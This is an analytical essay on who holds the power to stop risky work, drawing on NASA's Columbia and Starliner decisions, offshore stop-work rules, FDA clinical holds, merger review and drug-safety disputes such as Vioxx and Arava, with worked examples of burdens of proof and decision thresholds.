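NASA's safety staff lacked nearly all of these things in 2003. That January, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after liftoff and hit the left wing. The damage let hot gas into the wing during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

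NASA had told the Board that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". The Board found that this was not true in practice. Safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam strike but only listened and agreed.

Others had warned NASA about this weakness. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office that would be independent of NASA's programmes and have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. In 1990, government auditors pointed out that safety offices at NASA's centres still got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to oversee.

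By 2003, the shuttle programme was in effect buying safety services from the centres, and its budget determined how much it could buy. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the programme, the centre and headquarters, and had to independently assess his own activities. Safety staff who wanted to challenge a decision had to do so in meetings where, according to the Board, the other side almost always had more information and analytical capacity.

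Headquarters safety staff did sign the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly, which looks like joint consent on paper, but the Board found that collecting signatures from all the responsible parties "in effect renders no one accountable". Guards may similarly relax because somebody else is also watching. A task force had concluded in 2002 that NASA had no truly independent safety function with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission.

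### Who has to prove what

The day after Columbia's launch, engineers across NASA saw videos of the foam strike and began to study it. Some at the Kennedy Space Center asked the Defense Department for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Managers cancelled the request and apologized to the department because the engineers had not gone through the proper channels. When the team assessing the damage also asked for pictures, managers told it to show a "mandatory need" but did not explain how.

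The team therefore had to prove that the wing was in danger without the pictures that could have shown it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that NASA had "inverted" the burden of proof. In place of the pictures, the team relied on a computer model, although the foam was 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for.

Much the same had happened the night before Challenger's launch. In a teleconference with NASA, engineers at Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, recommended a delay because they feared the cold would affect the rubber seals. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later said he had no data to quantify the danger but knew the conditions were "away from goodness". NASA's booster manager disputed their case, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. None of the 34 people on the call was a safety representative, because nobody had thought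 to include one.

The burden of proof matters most when neither side can prove its case. Suppose NASA treats a claim as proved if it is at least 95% certain, and the engineers put the chance of serious damage to the wing at 20%. If the engineers have to prove that the wing is damaged, they fail and the mission carries on. If the managers have to prove that the wing is sound, they fail too, since they are only 80% certain, and NASA has to investigate. The two rules give different results whenever the chance of damage is between 5% and 95%, which covers most disputed cases. The officer who ended Rocket Lab's test flight could stop it because data was missing, without having to prove danger.

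A fixed standard of proof also doesn't account for how bad each mistake would be. If losing a crew is 1,000 times as bad as the trouble of taking pictures, the pictures are worth taking when there is more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that they will save the crew. If the chance of damage is 20%, a rescue needs only a better than 1 in 200 chance of success. Managers told the Board that they could not have done anything about the damage, but they had concluded this without studying the question.

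### The power to grant exceptions

Making managers prove that a spacecraft is safe creates a problem, because no spacecraft meets every requirement. NASA's list of critical items had 4,222 entries in its most serious category, where a failure would mean losing the shuttle and its crew. For 3,233 of these (77%), the shuttle flew under a waiver, an exception NASA granted when it could not redesign or replace a part. More than a third of the waivers had gone ten years without review.

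The shuttle programme controlled these waivers as well as its own schedule and budget. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended moving the technical decisions to an independent authority. It would set the standards, have sole power to grant waivers, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said in an article by Warwick for FlightGlobal.

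Such an authority would have more than a one-sided veto, because the programme would need its approval to fly a part that broke the rules. If NASA had instead created a body that could only refuse waivers, and nobody else could grant them, the shuttle would have stayed on the ground until NASA had redesigned thousands of parts. If the programme had kept the power to grant waivers and the new body could only object, flights could have continued, but any waiver the body had no time to read would have remained in force.

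The 2002 task force had proposed a simpler arrangement, in which an independent safety office, NASA and its main contractor would each hold one of three "keys" to a launch, so any of them could stop it. The Board thought this imperfect but agreed that an independent body should have the power to halt launch preparations, and wanted that body to be able to intervene after launch too. This mattered because the foam hit Columbia's wing after liftoff, when a key that controlled only the launch would have been useless.

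The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA to prepare a detailed plan for the new authority before the shuttle returned to flight, and to report its progress to Congress every year. NASA eventually set up separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health, which report outside the programmes.

### Starliner

In 2024, NASA again had to decide whether to bring a crew home in a spacecraft that might not be safe. Boeing's Starliner had carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the International Space Station on its first crewed test. Several thrusters failed as it approached. According to a NASA release that NASA Watch (2026) republished, the spacecraft lost manoeuvrability, but control was regained before docking.

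NASA and Boeing spent the summer studying flight data and testing thrusters on the ground. NASA then decided to send Starliner home empty. Starliner landed in New Mexico in September 2024, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March (CGTN, 2026).

This time, NASA kept the crew off the spacecraft without waiting for proof that it would kill them. The empty capsule's safe landing does not show that the decision was a false veto, because a landing with a 1 in 20 chance of killing the crew will still go well 19 times out of 20. NASA also had a good alternative, since the astronauts could wait on the station for another spacecraft, whereas Columbia's managers believed they had none.

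NASA's record before Starliner's crewed flight was worse. Its investigators reported in February 2026 that hardware failures, leadership missteps and "cultural breakdowns" had together created unacceptable risks, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA Report Reveals the Failures That Left Two Astronauts Stranded*. Aerospace America reports that NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry its crews at times overrode concerns about technical problems. Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator after the flight, said that Starliner should not have carried a crew when it did. According to The Space Review, he also said that inquiries into its two earlier uncrewed flights had not done enough about the root causes of their problems.

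Isaacman reclassified the flight as a Type A mishap, NASA's most serious category, which covers the loss of control of a vehicle as well as deaths. He said NASA should have done this from the start. According to ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026), he blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing on board and flights on track. Isaacman had less reason than his predecessors to defend the original decisions, so his criticism is easier to believe, but it was also easier for him to make. If he is right, the wish to keep flying still affected what NASA counted as an accident more than twenty years after Columbia.

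### A right that people can use

After the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 workers, US regulators required offshore companies to give stop-work authority to everyone on a facility. *What must be included in my SEMS program for SWA?*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, lets anyone stop work or refuse a task that creates an imminent danger, "without fear of reprisal". Only the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility can let work resume, after deciding that the danger does not exist or has passed, and the decision must be recorded.

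An imminent danger is any condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental damage. This definition is easier to apply to a frayed cable above somebody's head than to a mistake whose consequences appear hours later. The Deepwater Horizon's crew misread a pressure test that should have warned them the well was not sealed. The right to stop work does not help workers who believe a test was successful, because they see no danger.

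Fear is only one reason people do not stop work. A speaker at an offshore safety workshop, reported in the National Academies' *The Roles of Different Stakeholders* (2018), also mentioned lack of competence, poor communication, and superiors who override workers' views. The ban on reprisals addresses fear if workers trust it, and training can help with competence. But the right to stop work is nearly worthless if a supervisor always restarts the job at once, even if nobody is punished.

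In *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) examined what helps and hinders workers who might stop a job for safety. They concluded that stopping depends on procedures, technical conditions and relations with other people as well as the worker's willingness, and that the authority to stop has to be part of a workplace that supports it. As the quotation in their title suggests, someone who stops a job may be within their rights and still have an unfinished job, a waiting crew and an annoyed customer.

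*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) found that stops were common and were mostly about how to do the work, not about preventing accidents. For example, two electricians might pause because they need a longer ladder. Written procedures rarely led to a stop. These findings suggest that training workers to confront a reckless boss, though useful, prepares them for an unusual case. A company may prevent more trouble by keeping equipment such as longer ladders nearby.

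Small stops are routine on Toyota's assembly lines. A worker who notices a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line keeps moving. If the two of them solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work area, the leader cancels the call. Otherwise the line stops by default, so the worker does not have to persuade anyone to stop it.

Suppose stopping the line loses one minute of production, while a defect that gets through takes two hours to repair later. Pulling the cord is worthwhile if there is more than a 1 in 120 chance of a real defect. At that threshold, 119 out of 120 pulls would be false alarms, and the factory would still break even. A manager who scolded workers for every false alarm would soon have more defects. Frequent use also makes stopping routine. By contrast, when Thiokol's engineers asked for a delay, nobody had ever reopened a shuttle's risk assessment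 on the night before a launch, and the people on the call had no procedure for doing so.

### Would an independent officer stop too much?

Managers reasonably worry that an outsider with this power might stop work too often. An officer may lose their career for allowing a fatal launch but face only some grumbling for stopping a safe one, much as a regulator faces more blame for a harmful drug than for a delayed one. If the officer has no duty to deliver anything, the easiest way to avoid blame is to stop whatever looks doubtful.

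The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described three organizations that got their work done under independent safety checks. Naval Reactors, which oversees the US Navy's nuclear propulsion, sets limits within which the fleet runs its own ships. By 2003 those ships had travelled more than 127 million miles and completed over 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Managers in the Navy's submarine safety programme need permission from independent technical staff to relax its requirements. The Aerospace Corporation independently verifies that Air Force rockets are ready to launch, and these rockets had a failure rate of 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches.

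The difference between the Air Force and commercial failure rates is large, about 12 failures in every 100 launches, but the independent checks may not explain all of it. The two groups may have used different rockets or spent different amounts on preparing them. The Board also chose all three organizations because they had good safety records. These organizations show that an independent authority need not bring work to a halt, but they do not show how many safe launches or voyages such authorities delayed.

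People responsible for delivery will also stop work when the danger is obvious. NASA had suspended shuttle launches, sometimes for months, to deal with faulty wiring and cracked metal parts that could clearly have destroyed a shuttle. It did not do the same for foam strikes and worn seals, because earlier flights had survived them. An outsider is most useful in doubtful cases like these, but is also most likely to stop something safe in them.

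Organizations can reduce needless stops without making the officer responsible for the schedule. Before closing a treatment room, the officer can consider how cancelling twelve appointments would harm patients, without losing a bonus for cancelling them. If the head of the department disagrees with the officer's decision, the dispute can go to someone responsible for both treatment and radiation safety. Recording how often stops turn out to be unnecessary also helps, but the target should not be zero, because an officer who has never stopped a safe job has probably let some dangerous ones continue.

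## Regulatory holds, where silence lets the work proceed

A hospital's radiation safety officer can stop unsafe work whenever it occurs. But the FDA has 30 days to object before a company can start testing a new drug on people in the US. Under eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987), the company's investigational new drug application (IND) then takes effect unless the agency has imposed a clinical hold, an order to delay a trial or suspend one already under way. This is silent assent, a rule that lets an action go ahead unless someone objects in time.

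The FDA can also tell a company before the 30 days are up that it may begin. This only declares an intention not to object, as Montesquieu said of similar approvals, but the company learns that somebody has read the file. The agency sends such messages fairly often. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* found that 69% of applications to study plant-based drugs for cancer received an initial "safe to proceed" decision.

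Emergency research on people who cannot consent, such as unconscious patients, may not start until the FDA authorizes it in writing, even if the agency misses its deadline.

The FDA may hold a phase 1 trial, the first stage of testing, if it would expose volunteers to an unreasonable and significant risk, if the investigators are unqualified, or if the brochure describing the drug to the investigators is misleading. It may also hold a trial that excludes men or women from testing a drug for a life-threatening disease because the drug might affect their fertility or future children. From phase 2 onwards, the listed grounds also include a design that clearly cannot meet the study's aims.

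Another ground for a hold is that the application lacks the information needed to assess the risks. The FDA therefore doesn't have to prove that a drug is dangerous, whereas NASA's engineers had to prove that Columbia's wing was damaged. The company can proceed if the FDA doesn't object in time, but if the agency does, the company has to resolve the doubt.

### Who orders a hold

Reviewers recommend a hold, and their division director decides. FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), the drug centre's procedure, does not let directors delegate this decision further. FDA's *SOPP 8201* (2026) sets a similar rule for the biologics centre, which handles products such as gene therapies. The agency can give the order by telephone but must explain it in writing within 30 days.

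Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA must try to settle the problem with the company before imposing a hold. Suppose a reviewer calls on day 20 to say that the starting dose is too high. The company can lower the dose, or refuse and risk a hold. If it lowers the dose, no hold appears in the statistics.

Reviewers at the FDA's drug centre who recommend a hold must file at least a memo describing the deficiencies by day 30, but those who see no reason for a hold have until day 60 to finish their written reviews. A trial can therefore start a month before those reviews are finished.

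A full hold stops every trial under the application, while a partial hold might block a high dose and let a low one proceed. If a trial has already begun, a hold stops recruitment, and patients should come off the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

### After a hold, silence means no

To get a hold lifted, the company must address every deficiency in the FDA's letter. The agency should then reply within 30 days, but if it misses the deadline, the trial stays stopped. According to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025, the agency answered 263 of 288 company responses on time in fiscal 2024.

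The change of default makes sense. When an application first arrives, the FDA may have no reason to suspect a problem. By the time it imposes a hold, it has found a particular one, and letting the trial start because nobody had read the company's answer would ignore a known danger.

A company can ask the FDA to reconsider a hold, or sue. Regenxbio sued in November 2019 over holds on a gene therapy for eye disease, claiming that the agency had given no advance warning or reasoned explanation. The FDA lifted the hold two months later, though not necessarily because of the lawsuit.

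### The approval behind the silence

Even if the FDA says nothing during the 30 days, the trial still needs a review board's approval, and a dean can also block it. The Code of Federal Regulations lets the FDA disregard data from a trial that no board approved.

The board's approval doesn't cover everything the FDA would have checked. In fiscal 2013, the drug centre's most common reasons for holding new applications concerned chemistry and manufacturing. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives examples such as impurities that might harm people and a drug that breaks down before the trial ends. A hospital board of doctors and laypeople may have nobody who can spot these problems, so its approval is a weaker safeguard against them than against a badly designed consent form.

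Another of the FDA's examples is a trial that doses every volunteer at once with a drug that could cause an unpredictable reaction. In London in 2006, researchers gave six healthy men an antibody called TGN1412 minutes apart, and all six suffered organ failure. The British regulator and an ethics committee had both approved the trial, which shows that requiring someone to decide doesn't ensure that they decide correctly.

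### How often the FDA orders holds

The FDA's drug centre received 1,410 new applications in fiscal 2013 and put 125 of them (8.9%) on hold within 30 days. More than half of those became active within a year, so the FDA stopped fewer than one application in 20 for longer.

The centre's total for fiscal 2022 was 380 holds (259 full and 121 partial), but this also includes holds on trials already under way, so it is not comparable with the 125. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) reported that the total was the highest in 12 years and 62% more than in 2018.

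FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts* counts 1,960 new applications in 2025, and 380 holds would be 19% of that number. FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic INDs with Activity* counts 14,622 new and old applications with some activity in 2023, which would bring the share down to 2.6%. The 2.6% figure is closer to the right comparison, although the years differ and one application can receive several holds.

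The FDA's reports to Congress give later figures for companies' responses to holds, but not for the holds themselves. Responses fell from 344 in fiscal 2022 to 239 in fiscal 2025. The number of holds may have fallen too, but the two counts can differ because a company can respond to one hold several times or give up without responding.

The FDA's biologics centre put 26% of applications on hold in fiscal 2021 and 8.4% in the first three quarters of fiscal 2024, according to RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024). Christopher Joneckis, an official at the centre, credited the fall to earlier meetings with companies, new procedures and staff training. For cell and gene therapies, Outsourced Pharma (2024) cites FDA figures showing that the centre held 126 of 585 new applications (22%) within 30 days in 2021–2023. Inside Health Policy reports that current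 and former FDA officials found that a pilot programme in 2023–2024 had also reduced gene therapy holds.

### What the rates cannot show

The rate alone doesn't show whether it fell from 26% to 8.4% because companies wrote better applications, because the FDA stopped blocking safe trials, or because the FDA began to miss dangerous ones.

The FDA can look for missed vetoes by counting serious harms in the trials it allowed. It has no similar way to count false vetoes, because nobody gives the drug to volunteers in a trial that stays stopped. A trial that goes well after the FDA lifts a hold doesn't show that the hold was a mistake, since the company may have made the trial safe by lowering the dose.

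Cases where reviewers disagreed could provide better evidence. In the drug centre, a team leader who disagrees with a reviewer's recommendation should file a separate explanation. If trials that went ahead over a reviewer's objection turned out no more harmful than the rest, this would suggest reviewers recommend too many holds. Outsiders would struggle to do this study because, as CGTLive (2024) noted, only publicly traded companies have to disclose holds to their shareholders.

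The possibility of a hold also slows drug development before the FDA imposes one. In the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), Karim Mikhail, acting head of the biologics centre, wrote that companies fear holds and routinely submit more data than a first trial needs. An unnecessary six-month animal study delays the drug as long as a six-month hold would, but does not count as a hold.

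The short deadline may cause some holds. A reviewer who hasn't finished the toxicology data on day 29 must either let the trial start or put it on hold. If trials couldn't start without approval, the reviewer could keep reading. Marc Scheineson, a former FDA official, told Pink Sheet that questions tend to arrive at the last moment, and that some trials never come off hold. Peter Marks, who then ran the biologics centre, had said the centre's workload was one reason for the number of holds.

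The government is now trying to move more of the discussion ahead of the deadline. *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (Wu, 2026) reported that the FDA formally began a pilot on 15 September that pairs companies with research institutions. The proposal would also let companies submit applications in parts and receive comments as they go. Mondaq's *FDA Explores Expediting Clinical Trials* (2026) notes that the FDA's authority over trials would not change. But if its reviewers come to rely on the institutions, they may read the applications less carefully.

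At present, a company that changes a trial and hears nothing from the FDA may not know whether anyone has reviewed the change. According to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), the agency also wants a tracker that shows companies when it has reviewed a change and needs nothing more.

### Selling a drug

A company cannot sell a drug until the FDA approves it. If the agency misses its target date for a decision, the application stays pending. Of the applications filed in fiscal 2024, the FDA approved 76% of priority ones and 68% of standard ones in the first round of review. Refusals, like holds, are often temporary. Citeline reports that the FDA turned down 21 novel drugs in 2023 and had approved 11 of them by the end of 2024.

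A stricter default is reasonable for sales because a phase 1 trial usually involves 20 to 80 closely monitored people, while a drug on the market may reach millions. The trial also produces the evidence needed to judge the drug.

Under a 1938 law, a company could also start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960, Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the agency, received an application for the sedative thalidomide. She repeatedly told the company that its evidence was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. She was still blocking the application in late 1961, when doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects. In 1962, Congress changed the law to require the FDA's explicit approval before a new drug could be sold.

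People can rarely see what a veto has prevented, but in Kelsey's case they could, because companies had sold the drug in other countries. Her power did not stop the company from handing out thalidomide for testing, and it gave the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors. Later rules for investigational drugs closed this gap.

### Mergers

In US merger review, silence also lets the deal proceed, but the reviewing agencies cannot impose a hold themselves. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, and usually wait 30 days. If the agencies demand more information, the wait normally ends 30 days after the companies supply it. The companies may then merge unless a court stops them.

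The agencies can delay a merger on their own authority, but only a court can block it. The FTC has to persuade a judge to stop a merger after the waiting period, whereas when the FDA puts a trial on hold, the drug company has to persuade the FDA to lift it. Regenxbio could go to court too, but its holds stayed in force while it argued.

The FTC does not approve a merger by letting the waiting period expire. It let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, sued in 2020 to undo the purchase, and lost in federal court in 2025. By 2020 the two businesses had operated together for eight years, and separating them would have been far harder than stopping the deal. The FDA can more easily correct a mistaken decision to stay silent, since it can suspend a trial after only the first few volunteers have taken part.

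### Do regulators block too much?

Critics of drug regulation have long argued that the FDA is too cautious because people notice when it approves a harmful drug but not when it delays a useful one. If it approves a drug that kills 100 people, newspapers can print their names, but if it delays a drug that would have saved 1,000, most of their families never find out. In 1974, FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt complained that Congress had held countless hearings to criticize approvals but, as far as he could tell, had never investigated a failure to approve a drug.

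Suppose a bad trial does as much harm as a good one does good. A regulator who cares equally about both should stop a trial only if it is more likely to be bad than good. But a regulator who gets a tenth as much blame for stopping a good trial as for allowing a bad one has a reason to stop any trial with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being bad.

Schmidt's complaint is less true now. In 2023, two members of Congress wrote to the FDA about reports that holds on gene therapies were rising, and asked how many holds the agency had imposed and lifted, and how long it had taken (Office of Rep. Guthrie, 2023). The biologics centre's hold rate had begun to fall before the letter and kept falling afterwards. A company always knows when the FDA has stopped its trial and can hire lawyers to complain.

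The FDA may also be blamed for delays it doesn't cause. Harpreet Singh, a former division director there, told BioSpace (*Biotech leaders call for streamlining of INDs as FDA’s Trialblazer rolls out*) that most of the delay in early trials occurs at the hospitals and clinics that run them. If she is right, abolishing holds would remove a safeguard without making most trials start much sooner.

### A different threshold for each disease

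Even a regulator who ignored blame would have to decide how much evidence to require. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance that a drug with no effect will pass. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) uses US data on the death and disability each disease causes to calculate the threshold that would do patients the least harm overall. The best threshold was about 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and hard to treat, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By this calculation, the usual standard was too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer.

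A simpler model shows why. Suppose a trial gives each drug a score that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for useless drugs and 3.24 for useful ones. If the FDA approves drugs that score above 1.96, it approves 2.5% of useless drugs and rejects 10% of useful ones. Let q be the share of drugs that are useful, H the harm from approving a useless one, and B the benefit lost by rejecting a useful one. The cut-off that minimizes the expected loss is z = 1.62 + ln[(1 − q)H / (qB)] / 3.24. The table shows the share of useless drugs that would pass at this cut-off.

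| Which mistake is worse | If half of the drugs work | If one in ten works |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a useless drug is 10 times worse | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Approving a useless drug is 3 times worse | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| Both are equally bad | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| Refusing a useful drug is 10 times worse | 18% | 5.6% |

The usual 2.5% threshold is right in this model if half the drugs work and a wrong approval is three times as bad as a wrong refusal. For a fatal disease with no good treatment, refusing a useful drug may be much worse than approving a useless one. At a threshold of 18%, the trial would miss only 1% of useful drugs.

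But a looser threshold would also encourage companies to submit weaker drugs. If the FDA kept the 18% threshold while the share of useful drugs among those submitted fell from half to one in ten, useless drugs would rise from 15% to 62% of approvals. Patients could also find it harder to learn which drugs work, because few people will join a trial that might give them a placebo when their doctor can already prescribe the drug. The FDA would also face the separate problem of taking weak drugs off the market after approving them.

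The FDA already varies its threshold for approval. It can approve some drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit, while others must succeed in two separate trials, a much stricter test that a useless drug would pass only once in 1,600 attempts. Clinical holds allow the same judgement, since the risk to volunteers must be "unreasonable" as well as significant. For example, a dying patient might reasonably accept a risk of liver damage that the FDA should not let a company impose on a healthy student.

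## Drug safety monitoring and the power to withdraw

Once the FDA approves a drug, the company may keep selling it unless someone intervenes. Anyone who then wants to stop sales usually knows more about the drug than the reviewers did, because far more people have taken it.

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including even one case. If a million people take the drug after approval, about 100 will have liver failure. The Government Accountability Office's *Drug Safety* (2006) notes that trials also tend to be short and to leave out patients with other illnesses. Pharmacovigilance means detecting, assessing and preventing such harms. It can draw on better evidence than anyone had before approval, but much of that evidence comes from patients the drug has already injured.

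### From a report to a withdrawal

A company that learns of a serious reaction not listed on its drug's label must tell the FDA within 15 days. Doctors and patients may send reports too. The FDA's safety evaluators, who are generally pharmacists, search the reports for signals, which are patterns suggesting that the drug may cause a harm not yet established. Epidemiologists may then estimate how often the reaction occurs in people who take the drug and compare that with the rate in people who don't.

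GAO traced one such signal, for the painkiller Bextra. In 2002, the manufacturer told the FDA that the drug might cause serious skin reactions. Safety staff found several cases and recommended adding the risk to the label, which the FDA and the company did that year. By March 2004, the staff put the risk at 8 to 13 times that of similar drugs and recommended a boxed warning, the most serious kind a label can carry. The office that had approved Bextra disagreed at first, asked for another comparison, and accepted the warning about five months later. In 2005, outside advisers recommended keeping Bextra on the market. A few months later, the FDA asked the manufacturer to withdraw it, partly because of the skin reactions, and the manufacturer did.

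The FDA had no established criteria for deciding whether a risk called for a warning or a withdrawal. Warnings are milder, but they work only if doctors change what they prescribe. The FDA repeatedly strengthened the label for Propulsid, a heartburn drug that could disturb heart rhythm. Researchers found that a 1998 warning did not significantly reduce the share of users who should never have received the drug.

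Case reports are best at revealing rare reactions. Suppose 100,000 people take a drug for a year and ten of them develop a skin disease that normally strikes one person in a million each year. That is 100 times as many cases as expected, so somebody will probably notice. Suppose instead that the drug raises the rate of heart attacks by half, in patients of whom 1% would have had one anyway. The 500 extra heart attacks do far more harm but are much harder to detect, because each looks like an ordinary heart attack in an older person and the doctor may never think of reporting it.

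### A voice or a veto

The FDA can withdraw its approval of a drug, though it rarely does. GAO counted ten drugs that left the US market for safety reasons between 2000 and early 2006, and in every case the company removed the drug voluntarily. The possibility of formal withdrawal presumably helped persuade some of these companies.

The FDA staff who monitored drugs for harm could not use this power. The Office of New Drugs approved drugs and also decided what to do about them afterwards, with the Office of Drug Safety as its consultant. In 2005, the approving office had 715 staff and the safety office had 106. The main surveillance division wrote about 600 analyses in fiscal 2004, 71% of them at the approving office's request and 7% on its own initiative. Some safety staff said their analyses fell into a "black hole". The safety office could not give GAO a summary of the actions its staff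 had recommended in 2004, because nobody tracked them.

The safety office could therefore advise but had no veto, like an expert whom a review board invites but does not let vote. The FDA told GAO, however, that "consultant" understated the office's role and that the agency regarded the two offices as equal partners.

The European Union has a separate committee for monitoring drug safety, the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC), but it only makes recommendations. If PRAC recommends suspending a medicine with an EU-wide licence, the recommendation goes to the committee that assesses new medicines, and the European Commission then makes the binding decision. For medicines that member states have licensed separately, a group representing the national regulators considers the recommendation. The committee or group must explain its scientific reasons if it departs from PRAC's advice.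 This makes PRAC's advice harder to dismiss than that of the FDA's safety office, although others can still overrule PRAC.

In 2018, PRAC recommended suspending hydroxyethyl starch, an infusion that replaces lost blood volume, because doctors were still giving it to critically ill patients, whom it could harm, despite earlier restrictions. The Commission asked for a further review and PRAC repeated its advice, but the national regulators decided to keep the product on sale with tighter controls. A later study found that doctors were still not following the restrictions. PRAC recommended suspension again in 2022, and this time the regulators and the Commission agreed.

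### Vioxx

The best-known dispute over the American arrangement concerned Vioxx, Merck's arthritis painkiller. In November 2000, a Merck trial found five times as many heart attacks among patients on a high dose as among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the comparison group. The FDA's safety staff examined case reports in 2001 and concluded that the reports could not show whether Vioxx was to blame, since many users were old enough to be at risk anyway. The FDA added the trial's findings to the label about 18 months after publication, but not in the warnings section.

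David Graham, an associate director of the safety office, told the Senate Finance Committee what happened next in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* (Graham, 2004). He and researchers at Kaiser Permanente, a large health care organization, had spent nearly three years studying Vioxx's heart risks in patients' records. According to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*, the study covered 1.39 million people, 26,748 of whom had taken Vioxx. The risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death was 3.7 times as high on a high dose of Vioxx as on a rival drug, Celebrex, and 1.5 times as high on a low dose.

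Graham concluded that doctors should not prescribe the high dose. He testified that managers pressed him to change this conclusion and threatened to stop him presenting the study at a conference. The director of the office that approves new drugs suggested changing the conclusion because the FDA was "not contemplating" a warning against the high dose. At a meeting on 22 September 2004, a senior manager in Graham's own office called the study "a scientific rumor". Eight days later, Merck took Vioxx off the market, after another of its trials found a higher risk of heart attacks and strokes.

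Graham was a party to this dispute, and his figures for the damage are uncertain. In his study, he estimated that there were nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden deaths in the US. He got 88,000 to 139,000 when he applied the risks in Merck's trials to everyone who had taken the drug. But GAO found other examples of the behaviour he described. In February 2004, the FDA did not let a safety epidemiologist present his finding that antidepressants were linked to suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children. The directors of the drug centre and the approving office later told GAO that this had been a mistake.

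Graham also objected to the standard of proof. He said the FDA treated a drug as safe until somebody showed with 95% certainty that it was unsafe, much as NASA's managers had expected engineers to prove that Columbia's wing was damaged. He compared this to refusing an umbrella when the chance of rain is 80%. The umbrella comparison is loose, because a statistical test at the 5% level limits how often a harmless drug will look dangerous by chance, and does not give the probability that a drug is dangerous.

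His complaint still holds after the correction. Suppose 1% of patients would normally have a heart attack during a trial and the drug raises this to 1.5%. With 2,000 patients in each group, we would expect about 20 heart attacks in the control group and 30 in the drug group, but the difference would be statistically significant by the usual test only about 30% of the time. The trial would need about 7,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the harm. Anyone who treats a non-significant result as evidence of safety will therefore usually miss a harm of this size in the smaller trial.

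### Would a separate safety centre have done better?

Graham thought the approving office had a conflict of interest. Its staff had declared the drug safe and effective, so a warning about it was also a criticism of them. A reviewer who stops a drug before approval has no earlier decision to defend.

In 2005, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Dodd proposed moving the safety office into a new centre within the FDA, whose director would report directly to the commissioner. According to FDAnews' *Senate Bill Would Create Independent FDA Drug Safety Center* (2005), the bill included new authority to withdraw approved drugs and $500 million over five years. The centre would have had a one-sided veto over drugs already on sale and much of the independence that NASA's safety staff lacked.

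Even Sandra Kweder, who represented the approving office at the Vioxx hearing, said that an independent safety office merited consideration (Pink Sheet, *“Independent” Drug Safety Office Is Goal Of Senate Vioxx Investigation*). But Michael Enzi, who chaired the Senate health committee, opposed many of the bill's main provisions (BioCentury, *FDA safety bill introduced*, 2005). The sponsors tried again in January 2007. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist who had at first doubted the need for a separate centre, wrote to Grassley to support it (Senate Finance Committee, 2007).

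The main argument against the centre appears in the Institute of Medicine's *A Culture of Safety* (2007), a chapter of its report *The Future of Drug Safety*. The Institute, which advises the US government on health, agreed that the safety office was too weak. But it thought separate organizations would find it harder to weigh a drug's benefits against its risks, and the safety side would lose what reviewers had learned from years of trials. Critics had already described safety staff as too risk-averse and unfamiliar with what the drugs did for patients.

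Arava, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, gives this argument some support. In 2002, safety staff recommended its withdrawal because they thought its risk of liver failure outweighed its benefits. Graham was among those who thought the risk unacceptable. The heads of the safety office and its parent office disagreed, as did the approving office. Most members of an internal panel thought Arava was the likely cause in only 2 of 16 American cases of liver failure. Outside specialists found no case that Arava had definitely caused, though they thought it might have caused some. An advisory committee then voted unanimously that the benefits outweighed the risks.

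The approving office had not let the safety staff present their analysis to that committee, so the vote is weaker evidence than it looks. In 2010, the FDA gave Arava a boxed warning about severe liver injury and left it on sale. A safety centre with its own veto might have withdrawn a drug that was helping patients, but the existing system took eight years to issue its strongest warning.

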